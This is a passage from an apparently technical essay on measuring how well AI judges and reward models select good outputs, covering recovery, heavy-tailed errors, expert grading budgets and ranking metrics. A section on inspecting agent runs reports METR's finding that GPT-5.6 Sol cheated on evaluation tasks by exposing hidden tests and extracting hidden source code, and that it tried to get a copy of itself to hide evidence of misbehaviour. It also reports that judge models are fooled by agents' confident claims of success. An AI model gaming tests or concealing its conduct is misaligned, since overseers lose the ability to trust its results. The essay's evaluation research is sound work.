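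Rescaling the scores also changes overall agreement much more than selection. For each of five judges, Landesberg fitted a curve that converted scores into predicted reference grades without changing their order. The overall correlation rose by 23% on average, while recovery fell by only 0.3 percentage points. A rescaling that preserves order can affect selection only through ties.

Those five judges scored a shared sample of 500 prompts:

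| Judge | Overall r | Within-prompt r | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 47.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 43.6% |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 23.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 18.6% |

The normal benchmark does fairly well here, since recovery is within about six points of the within-prompt correlation for every judge. The overall correlation would overstate recovery by 11 to 23 points, but it ranks the five judges in the correct order of recovery, while the within-prompt correlation swaps the second and third. The overall correlation would therefore have been good enough for choosing among these judges, but someone using it to decide whether Gemini-2.5-flash was good enough to select with might have expected twice the gain they got.

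Within-prompt correlation doesn't fully predict recovery either. On samples of 300 prompts from two other datasets, the correlation was nearly the same, at 0.63 for RewardBench2 and 0.62 for HelpSteer2. But recovery was 87% on RewardBench2, with four candidates per prompt, and 50% on HelpSteer2, with two. Landesberg suggests that best-of-4 selection becomes useful at a correlation of about 0.4 on data like the main study's. On the curve behind that suggestion, 25% recovery needs a correlation of only 0.17, but GPT-5 had a correlation of 0.27 and recovered 21%, so the threshold is approximate at best.

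The choice of answers in the test matters as much as the choice of measure. Each prompt in the main dataset also had a fifth answer, a deliberately unhelpful one from the 70B model. When Landesberg included these, the overall correlation rose from 0.47 to 0.82 and recovery from 21.0% to 67.2%. Both rose because the unhelpful answers made some comparisons easy. GPT-5 correctly ordered 98.2% of the pairs that included one, against 67.6% of the rest (leaving out ties). It was no better at telling the other four answers apart. A policy in training rarely writes deliberately bad answers, so a test full of them measures a skill that is rarely needed in training. Switching from correlation to recovery does not solve this problem.

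### Ties, and asking which answer is better

GPT-5 used only about twenty different scores on its scale of 0 to 100. It gave equal scores to about 67% of pairs of answers to the same prompt, while the reference grades tied on only 16%. Ties were even more common at the top of the ranking. For 99% of prompts, at least two answers shared the highest score, and the final pick among them was random.

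A scale of twenty values need not cause this. In a simulation by Landesberg, rounding scores to twenty levels reduced recovery only from 57.6% to 54.9%, while rounding to five levels reduced it to 40.8%. The problem seems to be that GPT-5 gave most of the answers to a prompt the same one or two scores. Landesberg also rounded GPT-5's actual scores to twenty levels and saw no change, but those scores had only about twenty levels to begin with, so this test couldn't have shown an effect of coarse scoring. Landesberg's conclusion from it, that coarse scoring is not the full explanation, may still be true.

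If GPT-5 can tell the answers apart but doesn't express it in the score, asking it to compare two answers directly should help. On 7,000 pairs, this cut ties from 59.8% to 3.9% and raised recovery from 21.1% to 61.2%. In 3,662 of the pairs, the separate scores had tied although the reference preferred one answer. GPT-5 now chose between them 97.9% of the time, with an accuracy of 78.5%, so it had known more than its scores expressed. (The 7,000 pairs include 500 with a deliberately unhelpful answer, which inflates recovery.)

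With four answers per prompt, the results conflict. In an exploratory analysis of 3,741 prompts, ranking the answers by their pairwise results raised recovery from 20.7% to 51.3%, but almost none of these prompts had all six possible comparisons. When Landesberg ran all six on small samples, recovery fell from 26.2% with separate scores to 12.3% with comparisons for GPT-4.1-mini (100 prompts), and from 79.8% to 68.6% for GPT-5 (40 prompts). The comparisons also used more than twice as many tokens. GPT-5's 79.8% is surprising because the same kind of scoring recovered 21.0% in the main study. Landesberg doesn't explain the difference, and 40 prompts are too few to settle it.

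The study has one author, who took the stored labels as given and ran no training. Its four candidate answers came from three different set-ups, while in training all the answers come from one policy. Landesberg tested answers from a single policy in a pilot with 24 prompts, using GPT-4.1-mini as the judge and GPT-5.2 for the reference grades. The overall correlation was 0.70, the within-prompt correlation was 0.29, and recovery was 2.2%. This is the paper's most discouraging result, and it comes from the setting closest to training. But judging by the margin of error in the main study, a recovery estimate from so few prompts could be off by 30 percentage points in either direction.

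### A rare flaw at the top

An overseer can also rank the answers to each prompt almost perfectly and still select badly. Suppose one output in 1,000 has a flaw that makes it worthless, and the overseer gives it the highest score but ranks everything else correctly. The overseer misorders only the pairs that include a flawed output, which are about 0.2% of all pairs, so its pairwise accuracy is about 99.8%. If quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1, with flawed outputs at 0, the within-prompt correlation is about 0.994.

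| n | Best-of-n picks a flawed output | Average quality of the pick |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.50 |
| 16 | 1.6% | 0.93 |
| 100 | 10% | 0.90 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 0.37 |

Quality peaks at about 31 draws. At 1,000 draws the overseer's pick is worse than a random output, even though the overseer's scores correlate with quality more strongly than any real judge's are likely to. A test on 1,000 random pairs would find only about two disagreements with the reference, and these would be hard to notice among the cases where the reference is wrong.

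In a simulation by El-Mhamdi and Hoang, a similar failure arises without anyone deliberately building it in. A recommendation algorithm has one adjustable setting, and a simulated user's tastes drift towards whatever the algorithm has already shown. The measure used to choose the setting underestimates that drift. Across 100,000 random settings, the measure had a correlation of 0.8 with the user's true satisfaction. Yet the setting it ranked first had a true value of 986, compared with 56,539 for the best setting. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call the example suggestive and don't claim it settles what happens in practice.

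### Errors with heavy tails

In the rare-flaw example, the score was badly wrong for one kind of output and exactly right for the rest. More often, every score is a little wrong and a few are very wrong. The effect of strong selection then depends on whether high quality or large scoring errors become rare faster as they get more extreme.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, write the score as $U = V + X$, where $V$ is true quality and $X$ is the overseer's error. They call a distribution heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding a level falls more slowly than any exponential as the level rises. Power laws, which describe city sizes and large fortunes, are heavy-tailed, while normal distributions are light-tailed.

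Their simplest model of selection keeps every output that scores above a threshold $t$ and then raises $t$. If $X$ and $V$ are independent, two theorems describe the outcome (slightly simplified here):

- If the error is heavy-tailed and quality has a sufficiently lighter tail, the average quality of the kept outputs falls back to the average of all outputs.
- If the error's tail is thinner than any exponential and quality has no upper limit, the average quality of the kept outputs grows without bound.

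Suppose we keep only outputs whose score, the sum of quality and error, is at least 20. If quality and error are both normal with a standard deviation of 1, an output with 10 of each is far more likely than one with ordinary quality and an error of 20, so the kept outputs are excellent as well as overrated. If errors are heavy-tailed, a single error of 20 is more likely than two moderately rare values at once, so a very high score indicates a large error and gives almost no information about quality. An earlier post, *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, concluded that one shouldn't optimize too hard when errors are heavy-tailed, but that light-tailed errors impose no such limit.

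Kwa and colleagues then simulated best-of-n with up to 65,536 draws. In all but one of the set-ups, the error had half the standard deviation of quality, which makes the correlation between score and quality about 0.89. Quality kept rising with more draws when the errors were normal, but with heavy-tailed errors it usually peaked between 100 and 1,000 draws and then declined. The correlation was the same in both cases, so nobody could have used it to predict which would happen.

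Heavy tails also undermine the KL penalty. Suppose the share of outputs with an error above $t$ is $t^{-3}$, so that one output in a billion has an error above 1,000. A policy that writes such outputs 1% of the time, and otherwise behaves as before, raises its average score by at least 10 or so at a KL divergence of 0.15 nats, less than that of best-of-2. If it instead writes outputs with errors above a million, once in 100,000 times, it gains at least as much at a divergence of 0.0003 nats. In both cases average quality barely changes, because nearly all outputs are unchanged. Kwa and colleagues proved that, for any heavy-tailed score, some policy reaches an arbitrarily high average score at an arbitrarily small KL divergence, whereas with a light-tailed score a small divergence allows only a small gain.

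The theorem shows only that such policies exist, and a real run may never find one. Kwa and colleagues trained a small model, Pythia 1B, on a reward that included a heavy-tailed bonus for the word "the", and adjusted the KL penalty to hold the divergence near a fixed target. The model ended up writing "the" over and over, with rewards above a billion. The researchers had deliberately added the heavy tail, and they note that capping the reward would have prevented the result. A rubric score between 0 and 1 is already capped, which rules out this mechanism. But selection can still fail, as in the rare-flaw example, where the scores also lie between 0 and 1.

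El-Mhamdi and Hoang used a similar analysis to derive a rule of thumb for how selective one can be. If errors follow a power law and quality has an upper limit, they advise against selecting a smaller share of outputs than $\sqrt{r^{-2} - 1}$. With a correlation $r$ of 0.9, that means keeping at least the top 49%, and with 0.99, at least the top 14%. Selecting only the top 1% safely would require a correlation of 0.99995. These limits depend heavily on the assumptions. When quality also followed a power law, with a thinner tail than the error's, they found that selection did no harm until it kept about one output in four million, whereas the rule would have set the limit at one in 256.

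Kwa and colleagues looked for evidence of heavy-tailed errors in two real reward models, one based on Pythia 1.4B and the other called Starling 7B-alpha. The scores that Starling gave to 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model were close to normally distributed, as were the smaller model's scores for 30,000 strings of random tokens. Starling's scores for random strings were harder to classify. The researchers also searched for strings that Starling would score highly. The best one scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33 for ordinary text, but it was so improbable that using it once in a hundred outputs would add 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average score by only about 0.02. They concluded that both models were probably light-tailed. Their evidence is about scores, so it only suggests that the errors are light-tailed too, and 16,000 samples give little information about events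 rarer than one in 16,000.

### Errors that depend on quality

If those results hold for reward models in general, the overoptimization that Gao and colleagues repeatedly observed needs explaining, because light-tailed errors that are independent of quality should make it impossible. Kwa and colleagues think it happens because errors depend on quality. Whatever makes a reward model overrate an output may also make the output worse, as when padding makes an answer look thorough. They admit that heavier tails in the reward models Gao and colleagues used would also explain the result, and nobody has tested which explanation is right. The comments under *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* show that the assumption of independence was deliberate. Earlier work had already covered competing goals, and the aim was to show that selection can fail even without that conflict.

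One might hope to weaken the assumption a little and keep the guarantee, for instance by requiring only that the overseer is right on average at every level of quality. Kwa and colleagues give a counterexample. Quality is normal with a standard deviation of 1. For outputs within one standard deviation of the average, the score has a normal error with mean 0 and variance 4. For all other outputs, the score equals quality exactly. The overall correlation is about 0.52. This is how good the top-scored outputs are, compared with those of a jointly normal overseer with the same correlation:

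| Outputs kept, by score | Average quality in the example | Average quality if jointly normal |
|---|---|---|
| Top 10% | 0.47 | 0.91 |
| Top 2% | 0.32 | 1.25 |
| Top 0.1% | 0.42 | 1.74 |

Keeping the top fiftieth is worse than keeping the top tenth. Kwa and colleagues state that the average falls to 0 in the limit, which would make extreme selection no better than picking at random. This appears to be a mistake, because among the middling outputs, those with a quality just below 1 need the smallest error to clear a high threshold, so the average eventually rises slowly towards 1. The example still supports their point, because even extreme selection can never raise quality above 1, whereas with independent light-tailed errors quality would grow without limit.

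This overseer scores every outstanding or terrible output with perfect accuracy. Its scores are erratic only for middling outputs, and it overrates enough of those to fill the top of its ranking.

Selection would do harm if the erratic scores belonged to the poor outputs instead. If they belonged to all the outputs more than one standard deviation below average, the limit would be −1. El-Mhamdi and Hoang constructed a more extreme case, in which the error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of quality, so checking for bias or the overall size of the errors would not reveal the problem. Only the shape of the error distribution differs, with heavier tails for worse outputs, and the average quality of the top-scored outputs falls without limit as selection tightens. In an example from Majka and El-Mhamdi, the lowest-quality outputs tend to have the largest errors, and strong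 selection drives quality to its minimum. When errors are independent of quality, the worst outcome in the theorems of Kwa and colleagues is a return to average quality.

These constructed cases show that no correlation below 1 across all outputs guarantees that the top-scored outputs are good, but they don't indicate how common such errors are in practice. Experiments are needed to measure how well accuracy figures predict the quality of trained policies.

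### When overall agreement is the right measure

Overall agreement is useful for decisions that rest on averages. Comparing two models over thousands of prompts requires only the overseer's average score for each, and random errors on individual answers mostly cancel. If a single score is typically off by 0.2, the average over 5,000 prompts is typically off by about 0.003. Choosing one of four answers to a single prompt involves no averaging, so each score is still typically off by 0.2. Landesberg therefore accepts overall correlation as a reasonable check for leaderboards and other comparisons of whole systems, and asks for within-prompt measures only when the scores will be used to choose between answers.

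Averaging an overseer's scores doesn't remove a bias that favours one system, such as a preference for longer answers when that system writes longer ones. When two systems answer the same prompts, prompt difficulty cancels out of the comparison, so a high correlation that comes mainly from difficulty doesn't show that the overseer can compare the systems accurately. A more direct test is whether the overseer's averages put several systems in the same order as the reference does.

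Agreement about prompts is most useful for estimating how well a model serves its users overall, tracking that estimate over time, or finding the questions the model handles badly. In Landesberg's study, GPT-5's average scores for the prompts correlated at about 0.53 with the reference averages. That would help somewhat in finding the prompts where Llama needs more training, but much less in choosing which of its answers to reward.

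## Choosing the outputs to test on and obtaining reference grades

Easy comparisons can make an overseer look much better than it is, as they did in Landesberg's study, so a tester needs to use the kind of outputs the overseer will score during training. To do this, the tester decides how strong the selection will be, draws many outputs from the policy that will be trained, has the overseer score them all, and sends mainly the top-scored ones to experts.

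### Deciding how strong the selection will be

For best-of-n, the tester only has to fix $n$. A reinforcement learning run has no such number, and the obvious substitute, its KL divergence, can mislead. Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021), in *WebGPT*, taught versions of GPT-3 to answer questions by browsing the web, then used a reward model to improve the largest version in two ways. Reinforcement learning moved it about 12 nats from its starting point, and people preferred the result to the starting model 58% of the time. Best-of-64, at no more than 3.2 nats, reached 68%. (The 12 nats cover the browsing as well as the answer, so much of that movement may have had little effect on quality.)

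The increase in score is a better common scale, as Gao and colleagues advised. Suppose an earlier run with similar settings raised the average score by two standard deviations, measured across outputs for the same prompt. If those scores follow a bell curve, picking the best of 27 outputs gives the same increase. An increase of three standard deviations would take more than 400 outputs per prompt. A run likely to go that far needs new pools from later versions of the policy, because a pool of practical size from the starting policy will contain few outputs like those the run ends up producing.

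### Drawing and scoring the pool

The outputs should be sampled from the policy that will be trained, with the same sampling settings that training will use. Each prompt should have at least twice as many outputs as the intended $n$. The prompts should resemble those used to train the policy, but must not include any that the overseer was trained on. Nakano and colleagues used separate sets of questions for training the reward model and for reinforcement learning.

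Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback), built a public test in this way. They drew 32 answers to each prompt from one model, so the wrong answers were the model's own mistakes, not planted ones. They repeated this with four models because they expected some models' answers to be harder to judge than others'. They also state that 32 draws shift the distribution about as far as PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, would. But choosing the best of 32 answers gives a KL divergence of at most 2.5 nats, and Nakano and colleagues stopped their PPO runs at 7 to 12, so the match can't hold for every run.

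Outputs from a stronger model are a useful addition because they reach a quality that the current policy rarely does but may eventually reach through training. However, they also differ in style. When Nakano and colleagues compared their model's answers with popular answers from Reddit, they removed the citations and hired new graders, yet the comparison was still not fully blind because the writing styles differed. They had more trust in comparisons with answers that people had written using the same browsing tool. An overseer can pick up such differences too. If it ranks the stronger model's answers first because of their formatting, it will do well on a mixed pool but may still be unable to choose between two answers from the policy.

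An overseer can also be less accurate on outputs from one source than on similar outputs from another. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026), a survey of methods for judging robots, describes a verifier whose accuracy differed by eight points between recordings of robots and a model's simulated footage of the same tasks, apparently because of artifacts in the simulation. So it's best to keep a stronger model's outputs in a separate set and report their results separately. That set can be used to test whether the overseer can rank excellent answers, as long as it only compares answers from the same source.

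The overseer should then score the whole pool exactly as it will in training. In *OSReward*, Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested 27 models as judges of agents that operate computers. When they ran the same judge twice on the same input with some randomness in its output, 6% to 9% of its verdicts changed, although its average accuracy hardly moved. If training will use one verdict per output, the test should too, because selection favours outputs that scored high by luck, and averaging several verdicts would hide part of that effect.

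### Estimating several values of n from one pool

The simplest way to measure best-of-16 is to draw sixteen outputs, have an expert grade the one the overseer picks, and repeat. This uses sixteen outputs for every result, and testing best-of-8 means starting again. Nakano and colleagues describe a more economical estimator. Draw $N$ outputs for a prompt and sort them from the lowest score to the highest, so that $g_i$ is the reference grade of the output in position $i$. Then average over every possible group of $n$ outputs from the pool:

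$$\hat{Q}_n = \sum_{i=n}^{N} \frac{\binom{i-1}{n-1}}{\binom{N}{n}}\; g_i$$

The output in position $i$ wins a group only if the other $n-1$ members all come from the $i-1$ outputs below it. The numerator counts those groups and the denominator counts all groups. With 32 outputs and $n=16$ there are about 601 million groups, but the formula needs only one pass through the sorted list. For a pool of 32, the outputs get these weights:

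| Rank by score | n = 4 | n = 8 | n = 16 | n = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 12.5% | 25.0% | 50.0% | 100% |
| 2nd | 11.3% | 19.4% | 25.8% | 0% |
| 3rd | 10.2% | 14.8% | 12.9% | 0% |
| 4th | 9.1% | 11.3% | 6.2% | 0% |
| 5th | 8.1% | 8.4% | 2.9% | 0% |
| All others | 48.8% | 21.1% | 2.2% | 0% |

The tester has to decide the strength of selection early because the number of grades needed depends on it. In the table, five grades per prompt cover nearly all the weight for best-of-16 but only half for best-of-4. The pool should also be larger than $n$. At $n=32$, which is the size of the pool, the whole estimate for a prompt rests on one output.

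If ten of the 32 outputs tie for full marks, the overseer hasn't ranked any of them above the others, so each should get a tenth of the total weight of the top ten positions. Experts can grade just a few of the ten, but the tester must pick those at random, not by how good they look.

### Spending 1,000 expert grades

Suppose there are 200 prompts with 32 outputs each. That makes 6,400 outputs, but the budget covers only 1,000 expert grades, or five per prompt. For each prompt, the experts could grade five random outputs, or they could grade the four that the overseer scored highest and one random output from the other 28.

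To compare the two plans, we assume that grades run from 0 to 1, that the average grade varies between prompts with a standard deviation of 0.15, and that grades for answers to the same prompt vary around that average with a standard deviation of 0.20, which includes the experts' inconsistency. The margins below are rough 95% intervals.

| | Five random | Top four and one random |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts whose top-scored output gets a grade | 31 | 200 |
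| Grades spent on the top four | 125 | 800 |
| Average quality of a random pick | ±0.024 | ±0.032 |
| Average quality of best-of-16 | ±0.053 | ±0.027 |
| Gain of best-of-16 over a random pick | ±0.047 | ±0.029 |

Random grading gives a better estimate of how good the policy's outputs are on average. For the result of best-of-16, grading the top is twice as precise, and random grading would need about four times as many grades to match it. (The top four carry 95% of the weight at $n=16$. If the outputs just below them differ by 0.1 in quality, leaving them out shifts the estimate by about 0.005.)

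These margins treat the prompt as the unit of analysis because grades for the same prompt tend to be high or low together. The tester should first compute one result per prompt, then base the interval on how much those 200 results vary. Averaging the 800 grades of top-four outputs as if they were independent would give a margin of ±0.017 instead of the correct ±0.025. Under the assumptions above, the 800 grades give only about as much precision as 385 independent ones. Wan and colleagues complain that papers often report a verifier's agreement rate with no interval.

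If the goal is only to measure how good the best-of-16 picks are, spreading the budget over more prompts is even better. Grading the picks on 1,000 prompts once each would give ±0.015. But an expert may need half an hour to understand a difficult prompt, and then only minutes to grade each further answer to it. One grade per prompt also can't show whether the overseer ranked the best answers in the right order.

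Grading the highest-scoring outputs also finds rare flaws much more reliably than grading a random sample. Suppose one output in 1,000 exploits a weakness of the overseer and gets the highest score for its prompt. A random sample of 1,000 outputs has a 63% chance of including at least one such output, while the full pool of 6,400 has a 99.8% chance. Because these outputs get the highest scores, the experts will see them without having to grade the whole pool. The pool would probably still not contain an exploit that occurs once in 100,000 outputs.

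The grades on the random sample are for estimating how many good outputs the overseer missed. If 12 of the 200 random outputs are excellent, about 6% of the 5,600 outputs outside the top four are too, or about 336, with an interval of roughly 150 to 520. If the experts also rate 320 of the 800 top-four outputs as excellent, the overseer placed about half of all the excellent outputs in its top four. Without the random sample, we couldn't distinguish an overseer that rejects every unconventional good answer from one that finds them all.

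### Why a grade that picks the winner can't also measure it

Suppose five answers all deserve a grade of 0.70, and an expert's grades are typically off by 0.10 in either direction. The highest of the five grades will average 0.82. If a second expert grades that answer without knowing the first grade, the second grade will average 0.70. The first grade is too high on average because choosing the highest grade also chooses the largest positive error, even though the first expert is unbiased.

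Statisticians call this the winner's curse, and decision analysts call it the optimizer's curse, a term from Smith and Winkler's *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006). With three equally good options and estimates that have a standard error of 1, the highest estimate is too high by 0.85 on average. Real differences between the options reduce this excess. If the true values are one standard error apart, the excess is 0.54, according to Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction of the 0.22 in the original paper. At three standard errors apart, it is only 0.07. The excess grows with the number of options, and with 30 equally good ones it is about two standard errors, a textbook figure that *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* repeats.

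In tests of overseers, this most often distorts estimates of the quality of the best available answer, which is used in the denominator of recovery. Suppose the quality of five answers and the expert's grading errors both have a standard deviation of 0.10. The best answer is on average 0.116 better than a random one, but the highest grade is on average 0.164 above the mean. An overseer with a true recovery of 50% would then appear to recover only 35%. Regrading the expert's favourite doesn't fully solve this, because the expert often picks the wrong answer. The favourite is on average only 0.082 better than a random answer, so using it as the best answer would make the same overseer appear to recover 71%. The true recovery lies between these two estimates, and averaging more grades per answer brings them closer together.

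The curse also affects anyone who tries ten versions of a rubric and reports the best one's result on the same grades they used to choose it. They should choose the version on some of the prompts and measure it on the rest. One can also correct the winning estimate by pulling it towards the average, but unlike getting a new, independent grade, that requires knowing how large the real differences and the errors are.

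Selecting outputs by the overseer's score and measuring their quality with an expert's grade avoids the problem, provided the errors in the two are independent. Suppose the overseer's errors have the same variance as quality, and half of that variance comes from errors that the reference grades share, such as a bias toward confident prose. With normal distributions, the measured gain from selection will be 50% larger than the real one at every $n$. Nakano and colleagues mostly used a second reward model, trained on separate comparisons, as their reference. Its predictions matched human preferences well up to best-of-64, but they expected it to overestimate quality at larger $n$ and didn't find it reliable after reinforcement learning.

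### When experts disagree about excellent answers

An expert who grades well overall may be of little use for ranking the best outputs. Suppose each expert's errors have a standard deviation of 0.10 on every kind of output. If quality has a standard deviation of 0.20 across all outputs, two such experts' grades would have a correlation of 0.8. Among the top-scored outputs, quality might have a standard deviation of only 0.05, and the correlation would then fall to 0.2, even though the experts' errors are no larger. To rank those outputs as reliably as one expert ranks the full set, the tester would have to average the grades of sixteen experts.

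A single reference grade per output is enough to learn whether the top-scored outputs are good on average, because random errors cancel over 200 prompts. It is also usually enough to catch a terrible answer. It is harder to learn whether the overseer ranks excellent answers correctly. If two experts agree with each other only slightly more than they would by chance, low agreement between the overseer and one of them is weak evidence that the overseer is wrong.

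The tester can find out by having a second expert regrade about 100 outputs, most of them top-scored. That expert should not see the overseer's score or the earlier grade, and should receive the top-scored outputs mixed with randomly chosen ones, in random order. An expert who knows that an answer scored highest may look harder for its merits. If the regrades must fit the same budget, cutting the number of prompts from 200 to 180 frees 100 grades and widens every interval by about 5%.

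Dropping the outputs that human graders disagree on would remove from a test many of the outputs most likely to fool an overseer. Sun and colleagues had three people independently judge each of 1,019 agent runs, and two senior reviewers settled the disagreements. They then built a harder set of 284 runs, mostly from the disputed cases. The best judge model, Claude Opus 4.8, fell from 89.7% accuracy on the full set to 69.7% on the hard one, and the average judge fell to 52%. Part of the drop may come from errors in the reference grades, since trained people disagreed on most of these runs.

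Tasks with checkable answers avoid disagreement between experts. Frick and colleagues used questions from five benchmarks in mathematics, science, coding, general knowledge and instruction-following, where a program can check whether an answer is right. This check shows whether the outputs the overseer scores highest include wrong answers, but it gives every correct answer the same grade, so it can't show whether the overseer prefers the better of two correct ones.

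Frick and colleagues also dropped most prompts on which fewer than 10% or more than 90% of the answers were correct. They wanted to exclude lucky guesses and easy questions, but the filter also removed hard prompts on which accepting wrong answers does the most damage. A tester should keep the hard prompts if the policy will train on them.

Expert grades can also err in the same direction as the overseer's scores. Nakano and colleagues found that their graders had trouble noticing subtle fabrications. Requiring answers to cite sources made them easier to check, but it also rewarded the model for picking sources that graders would find convincing, whether or not those sources gave a fair picture. For answers that are important and hard to check, the reference grades may need to come from an expert who has several hours and is allowed to look things up, even if that means grading far fewer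 outputs.

### Inspecting the run as well as the result

An agent that works on a task for hours leaves a final result and a record of the steps it took. A grader who sees only the result can't tell an agent that solved the task from one that got the right output by cheating.

METR (2026), a research organisation that measures the abilities of AI systems, published an example in June 2026. It was estimating the *time horizon* of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is the length of task, in the time skilled people need for it, that the model completes half the time. The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same agent software. On one task it hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the hidden tests, and on another it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The estimate depends mostly on how one counts such runs:

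| Treatment of cheating runs | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement. But the first and last rows differ by a factor of more than twenty, entirely because of how METR treats the runs in which it detected cheating. A grader who saw only the final results would have produced the figure in the last row, unaware of the cheating.

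A test of an overseer must keep the cheating runs in the pool and count them as failures. If the overseer gives them full marks, training will make them more common, so they are the top-scored outputs the test is meant to catch. Leaving them out would make the overseer look better than it is. It would also remove the hardest tasks, as METR found when several of its informative long tasks were left with no data. The tester should write down what counts as cheating before grading begins, and should use the same task instructions as training, because METR believes the wording affects how often a model cheats.

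Sun and colleagues followed a strict version of this rule. Their graders read every screenshot, action and stated thought in a run, and they marked the run as failed if the agent gave a correct answer without having obtained or verified it in the environment. The judge models in the study were too lenient, accepting failed runs three times as often as they rejected successful ones. Removing the written record of thoughts and actions changed their verdicts far more than changing the screenshots did. Sun and colleagues conclude that the judges relied on the agent's own account, so an agent that confidently claimed success could fool them. A human who reads only an agent's closing report could be fooled in much the same way.

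Careful inspection takes a lot of time. The 1,019 runs took about 800 hours of human work, or 47 minutes each, including the repeated judgments and reviews. At that rate, the time needed to grade 1,000 short answers might cover only 100 or so agent runs. Inspection can also fail if the agent hides what it did. The incidents that OpenAI shared with METR included attempts by the model to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. So the graders should work from a log of actions that the agent can't edit, and use the agent's stated reasoning only to decide where to look.

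### A sandwiching study for training

Bowman and colleagues measured how often a non-expert with an assistant answered questions correctly. To find out whether such a pair could supervise training, a study would have the pair score a policy's answers, such as medical advice in Cotra's example, and have experts check the answers it scored highest.

The policy to be trained writes 16 answers to each of 100 medical questions, and the planned selection is best-of-8. Twenty people without medical training score the answers. Each person scores five questions with help from an assistant model and five different ones without it, so every question is scored by one assisted person and one unassisted person. The assistant model also scores all the answers by itself. Each person scores all 16 answers to a question, since two people may use the scale differently. At three minutes per answer, this takes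 each person eight hours. Unlike Bowman and colleagues' participants, the scorers don't see the correct answers along the way.

Physicians then grade the three answers that each of the three overseers scored highest, plus one random answer from those left over. With 16 answers and $n=8$, an overseer's top three carry 90% of the weight. Each question needs at most ten grades, for a maximum of 1,000 in total, and fewer where the overseers' top three overlap. The physicians see the answers in random order and don't know which overseers favoured them. They also mark any answer that could seriously harm a patient, because an average grade can hide a few harmful answers.

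The main result for each overseer is the estimated quality of its best-of-8 picks. All three overseers score the same answers, so differences in question difficulty cancel out when we compare the overseers. With the spread within prompts assumed earlier, the difference between two overseers would have a margin of error of about ±0.04. This margin ignores differences between the twenty people, who may vary a lot in how well they use an assistant, so the analysis should cluster by person as well as by question.

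Sandwiching also needs an expert result for comparison. This can be the answer to each question that the physicians graded highest, but its grade is subject to the winner's curse, so a second physician has to grade it again, which takes 100 more grades. The difference between the new grades and those of the assisted people's picks estimates how much quality the training would lose by using assisted people instead of physicians. It is probably an underestimate, because the physicians chose from at most ten of the sixteen answers. Harmful answers have to be counted separately, and 100 questions are too few to measure their rate precisely. If the physicians find none among the 100 answers that the assisted people ranked first, the true rate could still be as high as 3%.

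## Measuring accuracy among the top-scored outputs

Suppose a policy writes eight outputs for one prompt, and experts give them grades of 8, 7, 6 and so on down to 1. Two overseers score the same outputs. This table lists the experts' grades in the order of each overseer's scores:

| Rank by score | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | 6th | 7th | 8th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overseer A | 6 | 7 | 8 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
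| Overseer B | 8 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Overseer A ranks the best three outputs in reverse order, and overseer B ranks the worst three in reverse order. They score the same on measures of overall agreement. Both order 25 of the 28 pairs correctly, with a Spearman correlation (the ordinary correlation, applied to ranks) of 0.905 and a Kendall correlation (the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order) of 0.786. But best-of-8 selection with A returns the output graded 6, which recovers 43% of the possible gain over a random pick. Selection with B returns the output graded 8, which recovers all of it.

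The overall measures do correctly describe a weaker kind of selection, best-of-2, which draws two of the eight outputs at random and keeps the one with the higher score. With either overseer, the kept output has an average grade of 5.86. A random pick averages 4.5 and always keeping the better of the two averages 6, so recovery is 90.5%, exactly the Spearman correlation. They match because, with two draws, each step up the ranking adds the same amount to an output's chance of selection, and Spearman's correlation also treats every step alike. The match is exact only because the grades are evenly spaced. With more draws, the top ranks get more weight and the two overseers' results diverge. Measures of accuracy at the top differ mainly in how they weight the ranks, so the choice among them depends on how training or selection will use the scores.

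### Precision and reciprocal rank

People who build search engines have long measured the top of a ranking, because users seldom look past the first few results. Their simplest measure is *precision at k*, the share of the $k$ highest-ranked items that are good:

$$P@k = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \mathrm{good}_i$$

where $\mathrm{good}_i$ is 1 if the item in position $i$ meets the standard and 0 otherwise. If the standard is to be one of the two best outputs, A has a precision of 50% at $k=2$ and B has 100%. If it is to be one of the best three, both have 100% at $k=3$, because precision ignores the order within the top $k$. It also ignores how bad the misses are. A top two with grades of 8 and 6 has the same precision as one with grades of 8 and 1.

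Precision is a good measure when a decision treats several outputs alike, for instance when a developer fine-tunes the policy on the four highest-scoring answers of every sixteen. The standard for a good output should usually be absolute, such as "contains no serious error", because even the best quarter of the answers to a hard prompt may be wrong.

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Reliability Metrics for Reward Models in Large Language Models*, used a relative standard. They drew 256 answers to each of 100 prompts from Llama-2-7B-Chat and had GPT-4 grade them all. Then they checked how many of the 64 answers that a reward model scored highest were also among GPT-4's top 64. Random picks would give 25%. The ten reward models they tested scored between 36% and 46%, so more than half of even the best model's top quarter fell outside GPT-4's. The ten results are close together,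 and Chen and colleagues consider the measure poor at separating reward models.

*Reciprocal rank* is 1 divided by the position of the first good item. If only the output graded 8 counts as good, A scores 1/3 and B scores 1. The metric suits someone who checks outputs from the top down until one works, such as a programmer trying candidate fixes. It is misleading for best-of-n, which uses only the top-scored output. An overseer that always ranks a bad output first and a good one second averages 0.5. An overseer that ranks a good output first on half the prompts and far down the list on the rest also averages about 0.5. Best-of-n returns a good output 0% of the time with the first overseer and 50% of the time with the second.

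### NDCG

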